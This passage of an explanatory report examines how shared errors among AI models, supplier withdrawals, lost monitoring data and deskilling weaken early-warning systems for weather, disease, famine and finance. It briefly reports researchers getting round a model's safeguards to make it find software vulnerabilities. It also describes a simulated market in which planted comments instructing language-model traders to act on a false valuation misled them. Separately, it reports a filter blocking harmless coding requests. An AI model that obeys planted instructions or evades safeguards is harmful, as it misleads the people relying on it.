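Physics-based models share errors too. The European and American ensembles made similar errors in forecasting the landfall of Hurricane Isaias, which Google DeepMind's model forecast better. Adding an AI model to a set of physics-based models can therefore give forecasters a source that fails on different days. They would lose that benefit if they replaced the whole set with AI models trained on the same archive.

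Researchers have measured shared errors much more directly in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Random picking is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

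Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answers, but so were more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When a Google model and one from a company called Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers knew of no public link between the two, so a buyer would have had little reason to expect this.

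Statisticians express such overlap as an effective number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. However many models one adds, n cannot rise above 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven companies. Each model had to decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. The set deliberately included many sentences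 on which people disagree, so some of these errors are arguable.

The most recent models share even more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three models together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

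The leading models' errors were far less correlated with those of small models whose weights anyone can download than with each other, averaging 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a system can be independent and still too inaccurate to deserve an equal vote. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models alone, at 93.3 per cent.

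*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used a task closer to early warning. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events, in fields such as geopolitics, economics and health, whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure exaggerates the problem, because Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have a correlation of 1, even if they worked independently. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that the models are more alike than people are, but those figures come from other research.

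Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch, and found none. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the site's users are unusually skilled.

### Whether the models or the questions are to blame

Several models may fail together simply because a question is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues used, with a method psychologists use to score exams, which estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. Much of the apparent excess agreement then disappeared, and for some models it became slightly negative.

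The same paper gives a reason not to dismiss the earlier results. Its method estimates how hard a question is from how many models fail it. When the researchers applied the method only to OpenAI's models, it found almost no excess agreement, but the excess agreement reappeared as they added models from other companies. If nearly all the models in a sample have the same blind spot, the method will wrongly attribute their shared failures to the difficulty of the question. Hossain and colleagues partly avoided this by using the small models to measure difficulty, and the correlation among the leading models hardly changed. However, different questions may be hard for small and large models.

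If the models themselves cause the correlated errors, researchers do not yet agree on why. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, attribute them to training models on people's preferences between answers. In their experiments, this training raised the error correlation by 0.24 to 0.46, and ten forecasting agents trained this way were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. But Hossain and colleagues tested related training on three small models and found that the correlation fell slightly.

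An agency deciding what to buy needs to know why several systems missed the same event. If the event is hard to recognise from the available evidence, a model from another company will miss it too, and the agency needs a different kind of evidence. If the problem is how companies train their models, one trained differently could help.

None of these tests used outbreak reports or signs of famine. Warning systems that rely on similar general-purpose models will probably show some of the same overlap, but nobody has measured how much.

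### When everyone adopts the best algorithm

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field is planted with the same variety. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that a monoculture can leave society worse off even if the shared algorithm is better than every alternative each user has, because its errors hit everyone at once.

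Suppose three neighbouring countries share their alarms, and each country's system independently misses 30 per cent of outbreaks. Together they miss only 2.7 per cent, because an outbreak goes undetected only if all three systems miss it. If all three countries switch to an AI model that misses 20 per cent of outbreaks, but the same ones wherever it runs, 20 per cent will go undetected.

| Countries using the new model | Outbreaks that all three miss |
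| --- | --- |
| None | 2.7% |
| One | 1.8% |
| Two | 6% |
| Three | 20% |

The first country to switch to the model makes the whole region safer, but each later switch makes the region less safe, even though the switching country's own misses fall by a third. A health minister who judges the model by national results has good reason to adopt it, and no national test would reveal the harm to the region.

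Critics of this theory point out that it depends on the setting. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which Hedden wrote with Raghavan, who helped develop the original theory, mainly examines hiring. Hedden and Raghavan reject the common fear that a shared algorithm would shut more people out of work. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without, and the runner-up at one firm can be the first choice at the next. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

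That reassurance doesn't apply to warnings. A firm that overlooks a good applicant can hire someone else, but if every system misses an outbreak, detecting a different one doesn't make up for it.

Hedden and Raghavan accept one relevant objection, that several different algorithms together contain more information than one algorithm of the same quality. They propose combining the different algorithms into a single ensemble that everyone uses. In principle it would do at least as well as the separate algorithms, though they are unsure whether it is practical. Each of the three countries would then receive the output of all three original systems as well as the new model. Combining models with the same blind spot would help little, and an ensemble run by a single company would also go down whenever that company had an outage.

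### Banks and supervisors with the same models

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, applies the idea of monoculture to financial crises in *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of lecture slides (Danielsson, 2026). He argues that only a few firms can afford to build the most capable models, so most banks will probably use the same few models, along with data from the same few vendors. They will then see the same risk at the same time and try to sell the same assets. With nobody to buy them, prices will fall further than the news justifies.

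Banks can sell together even when they owe each other no money. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) calls the link "algorithmic coupling" and distinguishes it from ordinary contagion, in which one bank's losses spread to its creditors. Institutions can also sell together without modern AI. Danielsson gives the example of August 2007, when investment funds that ran the same strategies unwound them at the same time.

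A financial supervisor is supposed to give early warning by combining information from many institutions and noticing dangers that none of them can see alone. But public authorities generally cannot build a leading model, so they must either buy one from the banks' suppliers or run a less capable downloadable model trained on much the same data. Either way, Danielsson expects the supervisor to have the same blind spots as the banks. When every institution reports the same reassuring picture, people will treat the agreement as evidence that the picture is accurate.

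Danielsson adds that people come to trust a model because it works well in normal times, while crises are rare and leave it few examples to learn from. Trust would then be highest just when the model is least reliable. AI's speed would make matters worse, because a crisis that used to develop over days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours.

A simulated market supports part of this. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, first gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. After removing each model's response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, they found that the rest of the models' behaviour was correlated, and more so for more capable models. Sharing a supplier made no significant difference. If σ² is the variance of that remaining behaviour for one trader, the variance of the average over N traders is

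(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Only the first term shrinks as traders join the market. With the reported figures, even an unlimited number of models would have left about half the variance of a single model.

In the next experiment, language models traded an asset whose true value the researchers controlled. With accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The models' agreement helped because they were right. In another version, every model received eight comments in each round claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders.

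This was a severe test, since every comment included an instruction to trade on the lower value. It shows the effect of shared false information at least as much as the effect of shared models. A supervisor who reads the same market news as the banks could be misled by the same false information, even with a different model.

There is little evidence from outside simulations. In a small study, *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily recommendations on 24 large US-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. Excluding every case in which a model advised holding, all three recommended buying 97 per cent of the time in calm markets and 96 per cent of the time after the market had fallen. If models nearly always recommend buying, they will all be right when prices rise and all be wrong when prices fall, whatever their reasoning. Still, an investor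 who asked all three would have learned little more than by asking one.

However, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that in experiments at the US Federal Reserve, language models were less likely than people to follow the crowd and relied mostly on their own information. Models that never copy each other can still reach the same conclusion from the same information, so this finding contradicts Danielsson less than it seems to. But panics also spread when people copy each other, and AI might reduce that copying. Danielsson accepts that AI could also calm a market if it judges a shock to be minor and keeps buying.

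Researchers have begun to look for effects in real markets. Zhang cites a study in which trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) describes how Meng and Chen used US institutional investors' reported holdings to test a model in which systemic risk grows faster than the use of AI. Trading and holdings records do not show which AI an investor consulted, so such studies have to infer the AI's influence. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied standard measures of herding to AI agents trading in live markets.

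The claim about supervisors has even less evidence. None of this research documents a supervisor missing a danger because it used the same model as the banks, and Danielsson writes that supervision still depends mostly on people. The claim is therefore a forecast, though a plausible one, because language models from different companies often make the same errors.

Danielsson notes that supervisors hold data nobody else has, an advantage that a shared model would not remove. A supervisor who can see every bank's positions may be able to add them up and find that the banks have all bought the same asset, even if every model involved rates it as safe.

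## Losing the supplier, the sensors or the human skill

A backup warning system is useful only if it still works when the main one fails, and a good AI system may gradually make that less likely. Suppose a flood agency adds an AI model that forecasts better than its old method. Officials read the AI forecast first, and after a while they read nothing else. The old method is then hard to justify in the next budget, so the agency stops paying its gauge readers and does not replace a hydrologist who retires. The agency never decided to depend on the model, but it now has no other way to forecast floods if the model fails.

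This is a hypothesis, and there are counterexamples. The European weather centre kept its physics-based model running after it added an AI one, and the US National Hurricane Center combines both kinds of model. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to check whether spending on older channels falls after an agency adopts AI, and whether those channels, with the AI off, then perform worse than they did before adoption. So far there is evidence only on separate parts of the mechanism.

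A hypothetical example shows why closing the old channel can look reasonable. Suppose the old channel misses 30 of every 100 floods, the AI model misses 10, and their misses are independent. Suppose also that the AI model is down for 5 per cent of the year, or about 18 days.

| Channels the agency runs | Misses per 100 floods while the AI works | Misses per 100 floods while it is down | Average over the year |
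| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Old method only | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| AI only | 10 | 100 | 14.5 |
| Both | 3 | 30 | 4.4 |

An agency that replaces the old method with AI misses half as many floods on average, even though it misses every flood during the outage. But that average is based on the assumption that outages come at random. A war, a cyberattack or a trade dispute could cause a danger and cut off the model at the same time.

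### When Anthropic withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July, after 19 days.

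The interruption probably did little harm to warning systems, because Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order and its older models kept working. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the order. Their claim that it disarmed defenders was a judgment rather than a measurement. An agency that had relied on one of the models for two years could have lost much more.

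The order also shows that foreign users are the most exposed. It was aimed at them, and American customers lost access only because the company could not tell the two groups apart. A health ministry in Africa or Europe therefore has more reason to worry about a repeat than a US agency does. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner argues that companies now need permission in practice, although the administration calls the framework voluntary. Conner notes that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's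 request two weeks after the order.

US agencies had already lost the same supplier for a different reason. In late February 2026 President Trump told them to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. They had been using Claude for work such as analytical reports and document summaries, FedScoop reports. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also dropped Anthropic, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The department had a replacement within days, but the chatbot's information now ended in May 2024, according to an internal document reported by TechRadar. For the almost two years since then, staff had to supply the documents themselves.

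### A faulty update in July 2024

A supplier can also fail by accident. On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its software, which was meant to protect computers from attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. AI did not cause the fault. In Alaska many emergency call centres stopped working properly, and the state troopers published ordinary phone numbers for people to ring instead.

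CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not help computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, which took days in some organisations. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, detected by scanning hospital networks from the internet. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether those hospitals ran its software.

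Alaska's callers had a fallback because the telephones did not depend on the crashed computers and people were still there to answer them. An agency that had replaced its night staff with a model would have had no fallback, however quickly the supplier fixed the fault.

### What an agency controls when a company owns the model

An agency that rents an AI model controls the data and instructions it sends, the threshold for issuing a warning, and the warning itself. The company that supplies the model decides whether it runs, when to change it, and which requests to block.

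Such changes can matter even when the service never stops. Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, and Anthropic acknowledges that it blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. When the filter blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. An agency whose software sent such requests would get some of its answers from a model it had never tested. Filters on biology could cause more trouble for epidemic monitoring, where ordinary questions concern dangerous pathogens.

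The National Hurricane Center's best model for forecasting storm tracks belongs to Google DeepMind. The center has some influence over the model because its forecasters regularly send the company feedback. Meszaros reports that developers can update AI models within months or even weeks, while physics-based models are updated once a year at best. The public benefits because forecasts improve faster, but a model's record from last season is less informative if the company has since replaced the model.

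An agency can avoid some of this by downloading a model and running it on its own computers, where a supplier cannot switch it off. The agency then needs the computers and staff who can maintain the model.

### The famine network that went offline

In 2025, the Trump administration cut monitoring when it froze foreign aid and reduced the staff of the weather service. AI did not cause these cuts, but they matter to AI forecasting because the models need the data that monitoring services collect.

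The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which had warned of the 2011 famine in Somalia, was among the first to stop when the US cut aid in 2025. Its analysts combine crop reports, market prices and satellite images, and often predict major crises up to nine months ahead. Its managing contractor received a stop-work order on 27 January 2025, and the website went offline two days later, according to Context's *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts*. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* reports that the network published one report in May, compared with dozens in a normal year, and relaunched in June.

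Two substitutes covered part of the gap. The US Geological Survey put some of the data on another website, which its programme manager called "in no way a replacement". The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-led system, continued its assessments, but the famine scholar Alex de Waal told Michigan Public (2025) that FEWS NET had important advantages over the IPC. One advantage may be how far ahead it projects, since FEWS NET (2025) describes itself as the only global programme that makes eight-month projections.

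The clearest measured effect of the interruption was on other organizations' estimates. FEWS NET normally completes three rounds of assessment a year, and the interruption affected two of them. The World Bank's preliminary estimate of hunger in 2025 therefore drew on only one round, according to its *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026). The number of people who went hungry because aid came late or went to the wrong place is unknown, and hard to separate from the effect of the aid cuts themselves.

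Restoring fieldwork takes much longer than restoring a website. FEWS NET planned to return to full coverage over several months and fill the gaps in its data, but nobody can go back and record the price of grain at a market in March. Other organisations had also cut fieldwork. The World Food Programme interviewed 1.1 million households in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. In some places, organisations disbanded networks of interviewers and local contacts that had taken years to build. In March 2026, only two of 18 countries in West and Central Africa could collect new data for their regional hunger assessment.

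Missing data can make hunger appear to fall. The annual Global Report on Food Crises counted 296 million people facing high levels of acute food insecurity in 2024 and 266 million in 2025. But the number of countries and territories covered also fell, from 53 to 47, because funding cuts and fighting had reduced the available data to the lowest level in a decade, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Food crises* (2026). Among the people covered, the share facing high levels of acute food insecurity rose slightly, from 22.3 to 22.9 per cent.

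AI could have filled only part of the gap. A model can still estimate rainfall and harvests from satellite images, which is useful where interviewers cannot travel, but it is much less able to detect whether families have started skipping meals. The World Bank's economists write that "no amount of algorithmic sophistication" can make up for not knowing whether conditions are changing. A model trained on household surveys also needs new surveys to correct it, just as Google Flu Trends needed official flu figures.

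FEWS NET had new gaps in 2026. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that by August its Somalia page had not been updated for weeks, and its regular outlook on food assistance needs omitted Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. The United States had cut aid to all three. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior US aid official, suspects that the administration did not want its own system to document the damage. The State Department told NPR that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. Whatever the reason, a government that funds a public warning service can stop it from covering a particular country, and better software would not prevent that.

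The same cuts also reduced support for disease monitoring. The US Agency for International Development had paid for laboratories, the transport of samples and surveillance where diseases pass from animals to people. Mirugwe (2026), in *The cost of blind spots*, argues that ending about 83 per cent of the agency's programmes weakened the detection of outbreaks worldwide. AI that searches the news may still find a rumour of haemorrhagic fever, but somebody has to take a blood sample to a laboratory to confirm it.

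### Fewer weather balloons

The evidence on weather is less alarming. Weather balloons carry radiosondes, instruments that measure temperature, humidity and wind as they rise. On 20 March 2025, two US stations stopped their regular launches because they lacked staff, according to the National Weather Service's *Suspension of Radiosonde Observations at Omaha, Nebraska, and Rapid City, South Dakota* (2025). Six more cut their launches from two a day to one, according to its *Reduction of Radiosonde Observations (RAOB) to One Flight Per Day* (2025). About 100 stations normally launch two balloons a day, so the service lost 10 of roughly 200 daily flights, or 5 per cent. Neither notice gave an end date.

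Scientists and former officials quoted in ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches* predicted that forecasts would become less accurate. Three months later, the meteorologist Cliff Mass (2025) checked the official scores and found no decline. Five-day rain forecasts for the United States were better in March 2025 than in March 2024. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of cuts at these eight stations, since they applied to only the last 12 days of the month. Mass also points out that 2025 may have been an easier year to forecast, and that a proper test would rerun the forecasts for the same period with different amounts of balloon data.

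Mass estimates that satellites now supply about 99 per cent of weather data, which is a good reason to expect the cuts to have a small effect. But *Weather balloon launch cuts*, from The Eyewall, explains that forecasters also use balloons to calibrate satellite readings and check their models. A balloon reading can therefore matter more than its share of the data suggests. In January 2026 the head of the European weather centre told AFP that the announced US cuts had so far had "no operational impact", though he was worried about losing observations in future.

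AI models need observations too, because they start from the current state of the atmosphere. *HealDA* (2026) describes an AI system that estimates that state directly from instrument readings. When its developers removed one group of inputs, mainly winds derived from satellite images and temperature and humidity from satellite navigation signals, the forecasts lost about three to six hours of useful lead time, meaning they were only as accurate as forecasts that had previously looked that much further ahead.

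Weather forecasting has traditionally gained about a day of lead time per decade, or 2.4 hours a year, so this loss would cancel one to two and a half years of progress at that pace. AI has made progress faster. Google's *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which learns from raw observations as well as analyses, gained about six hours over the version released a little more than a year earlier. Better models could therefore hide the effect of losing instruments, because the average score would still rise, but more slowly than it would have with all the data.

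HealDA's estimates lost the most accuracy when the inputs disappeared without warning, and retraining the model without them recovered much of the loss. A weather service that depends on a company's model has to wait for the company to retrain it.

*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can tolerate missing stations. Its forecasting model's errors hardly changed when a random 30 per cent of surface stations were withheld, and increased only slightly when half were. This is reassuring about breakdowns and late reports, but less so about budget cuts. Random removal leaves working stations near most of the missing ones, whereas a government that closes its weather service removes all the stations in its country. The model also kept its satellite data throughout and had been trained on the full set of stations.

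### Doctors, pilots and forecasters

Skill loss appears when people no longer have a machine they relied on and do worse than they did before they had it. It differs from automation bias, in which people accept a machine's errors while using it.

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to find polyps during colonoscopy. Doctors then did some examinations with AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the change and the three months after.

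| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided, before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for patients' age and sex.

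Other changes might explain the fall in detection. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74 per cent more than in the first, and hurried doctors find fewer growths. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the unaided rate in the first period, although trials generally find that such tools increase detection. Either the patients or the working conditions had changed, or the doctors had begun to look less carefully whether the AI was on or off. The study covered only three months after the change, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts or whether practice reverses it.

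Aviation has a longer history of automation, and evidence from it suggests that some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who said they tended to think about the flight while the automation was on did better at these tasks. The sample was small, and the study compared pilots with each other and with expected standards, not with their own earlier performance.

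This is worrying for warning systems because the work of forecasters and analysts is nearly all of the second kind. It also suggests that people can keep a skill by using it while the machine runs, for instance by making their own forecast before reading the model's.

Forecasters have long worried about this, but there seem to be no comparable measurements for them or for intelligence analysts. In 1977 the American meteorologist Leonard Snellman warned of "meteorological cancer", his term for forecasters passing on computer output instead of practising meteorology. Computer guidance has since become far more important, and public forecasts have become much better. The National Hurricane Center's director told Meszaros that its errors in forecasting storm strength are about half what they were at the time of Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Even if forecasters did lose some skill at working unaided,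 the public still gained a great deal when the computers worked.

AI could make lost forecasting skill harder to rebuild, because people learn less from a correct forecast if they cannot tell what made it correct. A forecaster who disagrees with a physics-based model's forecast can examine how the simulated winds and pressures produced it. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, told Meszaros that he doesn't know why the new AI models get the right answer.

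The Polish doctors could practise every working day, because more than a fifth of their patients had the growths they were looking for. People who watch for famines or new diseases may see a real one only every few years. Their unaided skill might fade sooner than the doctors' did, but they may also have had less of it to begin with.

### Countries that never had the older channel

These concerns apply to institutions that already have a forecasting capability to lose. If a country with no flood forecasts adopts a cheap AI model, it moves from the first row of the table above to the third, and its average misses fall from 100 to 14.5 per 100 floods. An outage would only return it to having no forecasts, so the risk of one is a poor reason to refuse the model.

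India's monsoon forecasts are the largest example, although India has a substantial weather service of its own. The agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers the probability of the rains arriving, based on two AI models, Google's NeuralGCM and one from the European centre. Farmers need to know when the lasting rains will begin, because seeds sown after a false start can die.

The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached southern India very early, then stalled, and more than two dry weeks followed. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that both models captured the overall pattern in 35-day forecasts starting on 20 May and beat the baseline forecast on most measures. The study evaluated the forecasts, so it does not show how much the messages increased harvests.

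Kenya adds capacity in another way, with malnutrition forecasts that its own drought agency shows on a government dashboard. These forecasts cannot replace a global network, but a foreign donor has less power to shut them down than it had with FEWS NET. FEWS NET helped many countries develop local warning systems, according to *AI and Global Food Security*.

New users can become dependent too. Farmers who stop watching for local signs of rain, or who borrow money because of a forecast, could be worse off after an outage than if they had never received the forecasts. A donor might also decide that a country with an AI forecast no longer needs weather stations. Anyone can download both of the models used in India, so a ministry with the right staff could keep running them without the supplier's permission. It would still need a new estimate of the atmosphere's current state every day, which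 weather centres produce using balloons, satellites and stations that other governments pay for.

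## Why failures are hard to detect before a disaster

Most of the failures described so far are invisible until a disaster happens. When a detector raises no alarm, there may be no danger, or the detector may be broken. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, found this problem when it evaluated EIOS, which its analysts use to search for outbreaks abroad. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analysts relied on 56 sources in EIOS. In December 2023, 35 of these were active, five were marked as inactive, and the other 16 had supplied no articles but were not marked as inactive. Nobody routinely checked for this, so an analyst could easily have mistaken a source that no longer worked for one with nothing to report.

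Years without an alarm or a disaster provide little evidence about whether a detector works. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that their detector is broken, and that a working one never raises a false alarm. A year with no alarm and no disaster is then equally likely whether or not the detector works, so after ten such years the chance that it is broken is still 10 per cent. False alarms make a breakdown easier to notice. If a working detector raises one in 1 per cent of weeks, five years of complete silence increase the chance that it is broken to about 60 per cent. An agency that cuts its false alarms will therefore take longer to notice a breakdown.

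### How many events a test needs

Suppose instead that a detector has faced ten real events and caught them all. If its true miss rate is m, and the events are independent, the chance of a perfect record over n events is (1 − m)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out a miss rate only if it would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

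which for ten events is 26 per cent. This is an upper limit rather than a best estimate, and the detector may be much better than that. But a detector that misses a quarter of all disasters could quite easily have the same perfect record.

| Events in a row without a miss | Highest miss rate not ruled out | Time needed at one event a decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 100 years |
| 20 | 14% | 200 years |
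| 59 | 5% | 590 years |
| 299 | 1% | 2,990 years |

If the detector misses one event, showing that its miss rate is below 5 per cent would take 93 events, instead of the 59 needed with no misses.

The calculation also assumes that the detector stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the old record is little help in judging the new version, and the count largely restarts. Pooling countries shortens the wait, since 30 countries with one event a decade each would have 59 events in about 20 years. But pooling works only if the detector performs about equally well everywhere, and performance varied between countries in the 24-country study of outbreak news.

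### Near misses, simulations and hidden cases

Agencies can't wait 590 years to observe 59 disasters, so they need other evidence. One possible source is near misses, such as an outbreak that dies out after 40 cases or a bank that the regulator rescues over a weekend. If there are ten near misses for every disaster, 59 events of either kind take about 54 years. However, these events are good evidence about disasters only if the detector misses both kinds equally often. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones forecast weaker ones as well as the full version did, but failed on Category 5 storms. Near misses are better for finding particular faults, such as the bad chip exposed by the 1980 nuclear false alarm, than for estimating how often a system will fail.

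An agency can also simulate outbreaks by slipping invented reports into the day's news and counting how many the software flags. It could run 59 such tests in an afternoon. They would show whether the software works at all, which ten years without an outbreak would not. But the staff who write the reports decide what an outbreak looks like, so a pass shows only that the software can detect the kinds of outbreak they thought of.

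Tests on past events that the developers kept out of the training data avoid this weakness because the events really happened. Zhang and colleagues tested models on record-breaking weather from years after 2017, when most of the models' training data ended. But the version of GraphCast they tested on 2020 had trained on data up to 2019, so some of the 2020 records may not have exceeded what was in its training data. That could only have helped GraphCast, which still did worse than the physics-based model in their comparison.

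Leaks are a much bigger problem with language models. Anyone can show a model the first news reports from Guinea in March 2014 and ask whether they point to a large epidemic. But the model has read thousands of later articles about Ebola in West Africa, and it may simply remember the answer. Suppose that a model detects 70 per cent of outbreaks it has never read about, and remembers the outcome of 80 per cent of the outbreaks in the test. Its measured sensitivity is then

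0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94

so the test suggests that it misses 6 per cent of outbreaks when it will miss 30 per cent of new ones. Removing names and dates may not help if the model recognises the story. The safe approach is to use only events from after the training data end, but for a model released this year there may be no suitable disaster at all.

### When a warning changes what happens

Even a long record can mislead if people acted on the warnings, because each disaster they prevent makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose a health agency issues 100 warnings, 40 of which would have been followed by an epidemic without any response. The authorities act on half of the warnings, chosen at random, and prevent every epidemic that would have followed those warnings. Only 20 epidemics follow the other warnings, so the share of correct warnings appears to be 20 per cent instead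 of 40. If another ten epidemics came without a warning, the agency's sensitivity also appears to be 67 per cent (20 of 30) instead of 80 per cent (40 of 50).

Warnings are hard to evaluate when people's responses change whether the predicted event happens. Weather forecasters mostly avoid this problem, because a hurricane comes ashore whether or not people evacuate. But action can prevent an epidemic, famine or war, which can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Warnings about banks can instead look more accurate than they were, because they can cause failures. If a regulator warns about ten banks, two of which would have failed anyway, and frightened depositors bring down three more, the warnings appear to have been right five times out of ten.

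Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Here the data depend on the model, so D(θ) stands for the data that appear once people use a model with settings θ. The average error in use, called the performative risk, is

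PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where Z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ measures the model's error on it. Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting each new model to the data that appeared under the last one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model if the error measure meets certain conditions and the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that there may be no single stable model when predictions strongly influence outcomes.

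*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses a simpler version that shows what would happen to a warning system. In it, s is the risk if nobody reacts, f is the forecast, and β is the effect of the forecast on the outcome. The actual rate of disasters is s + β × f, and retraining sets the model's next forecast to that rate. β is negative when people heed the warnings. The table assumes that s is 60 per cent and that the first model was trained on data collected before anyone used forecasts.

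| Round | Forecast (β = −0.5) | Actual rate | Forecast (β = −1) | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 0% | 60% |
| 3 | 45% | 37.5% | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 41% | 0% | 60% |

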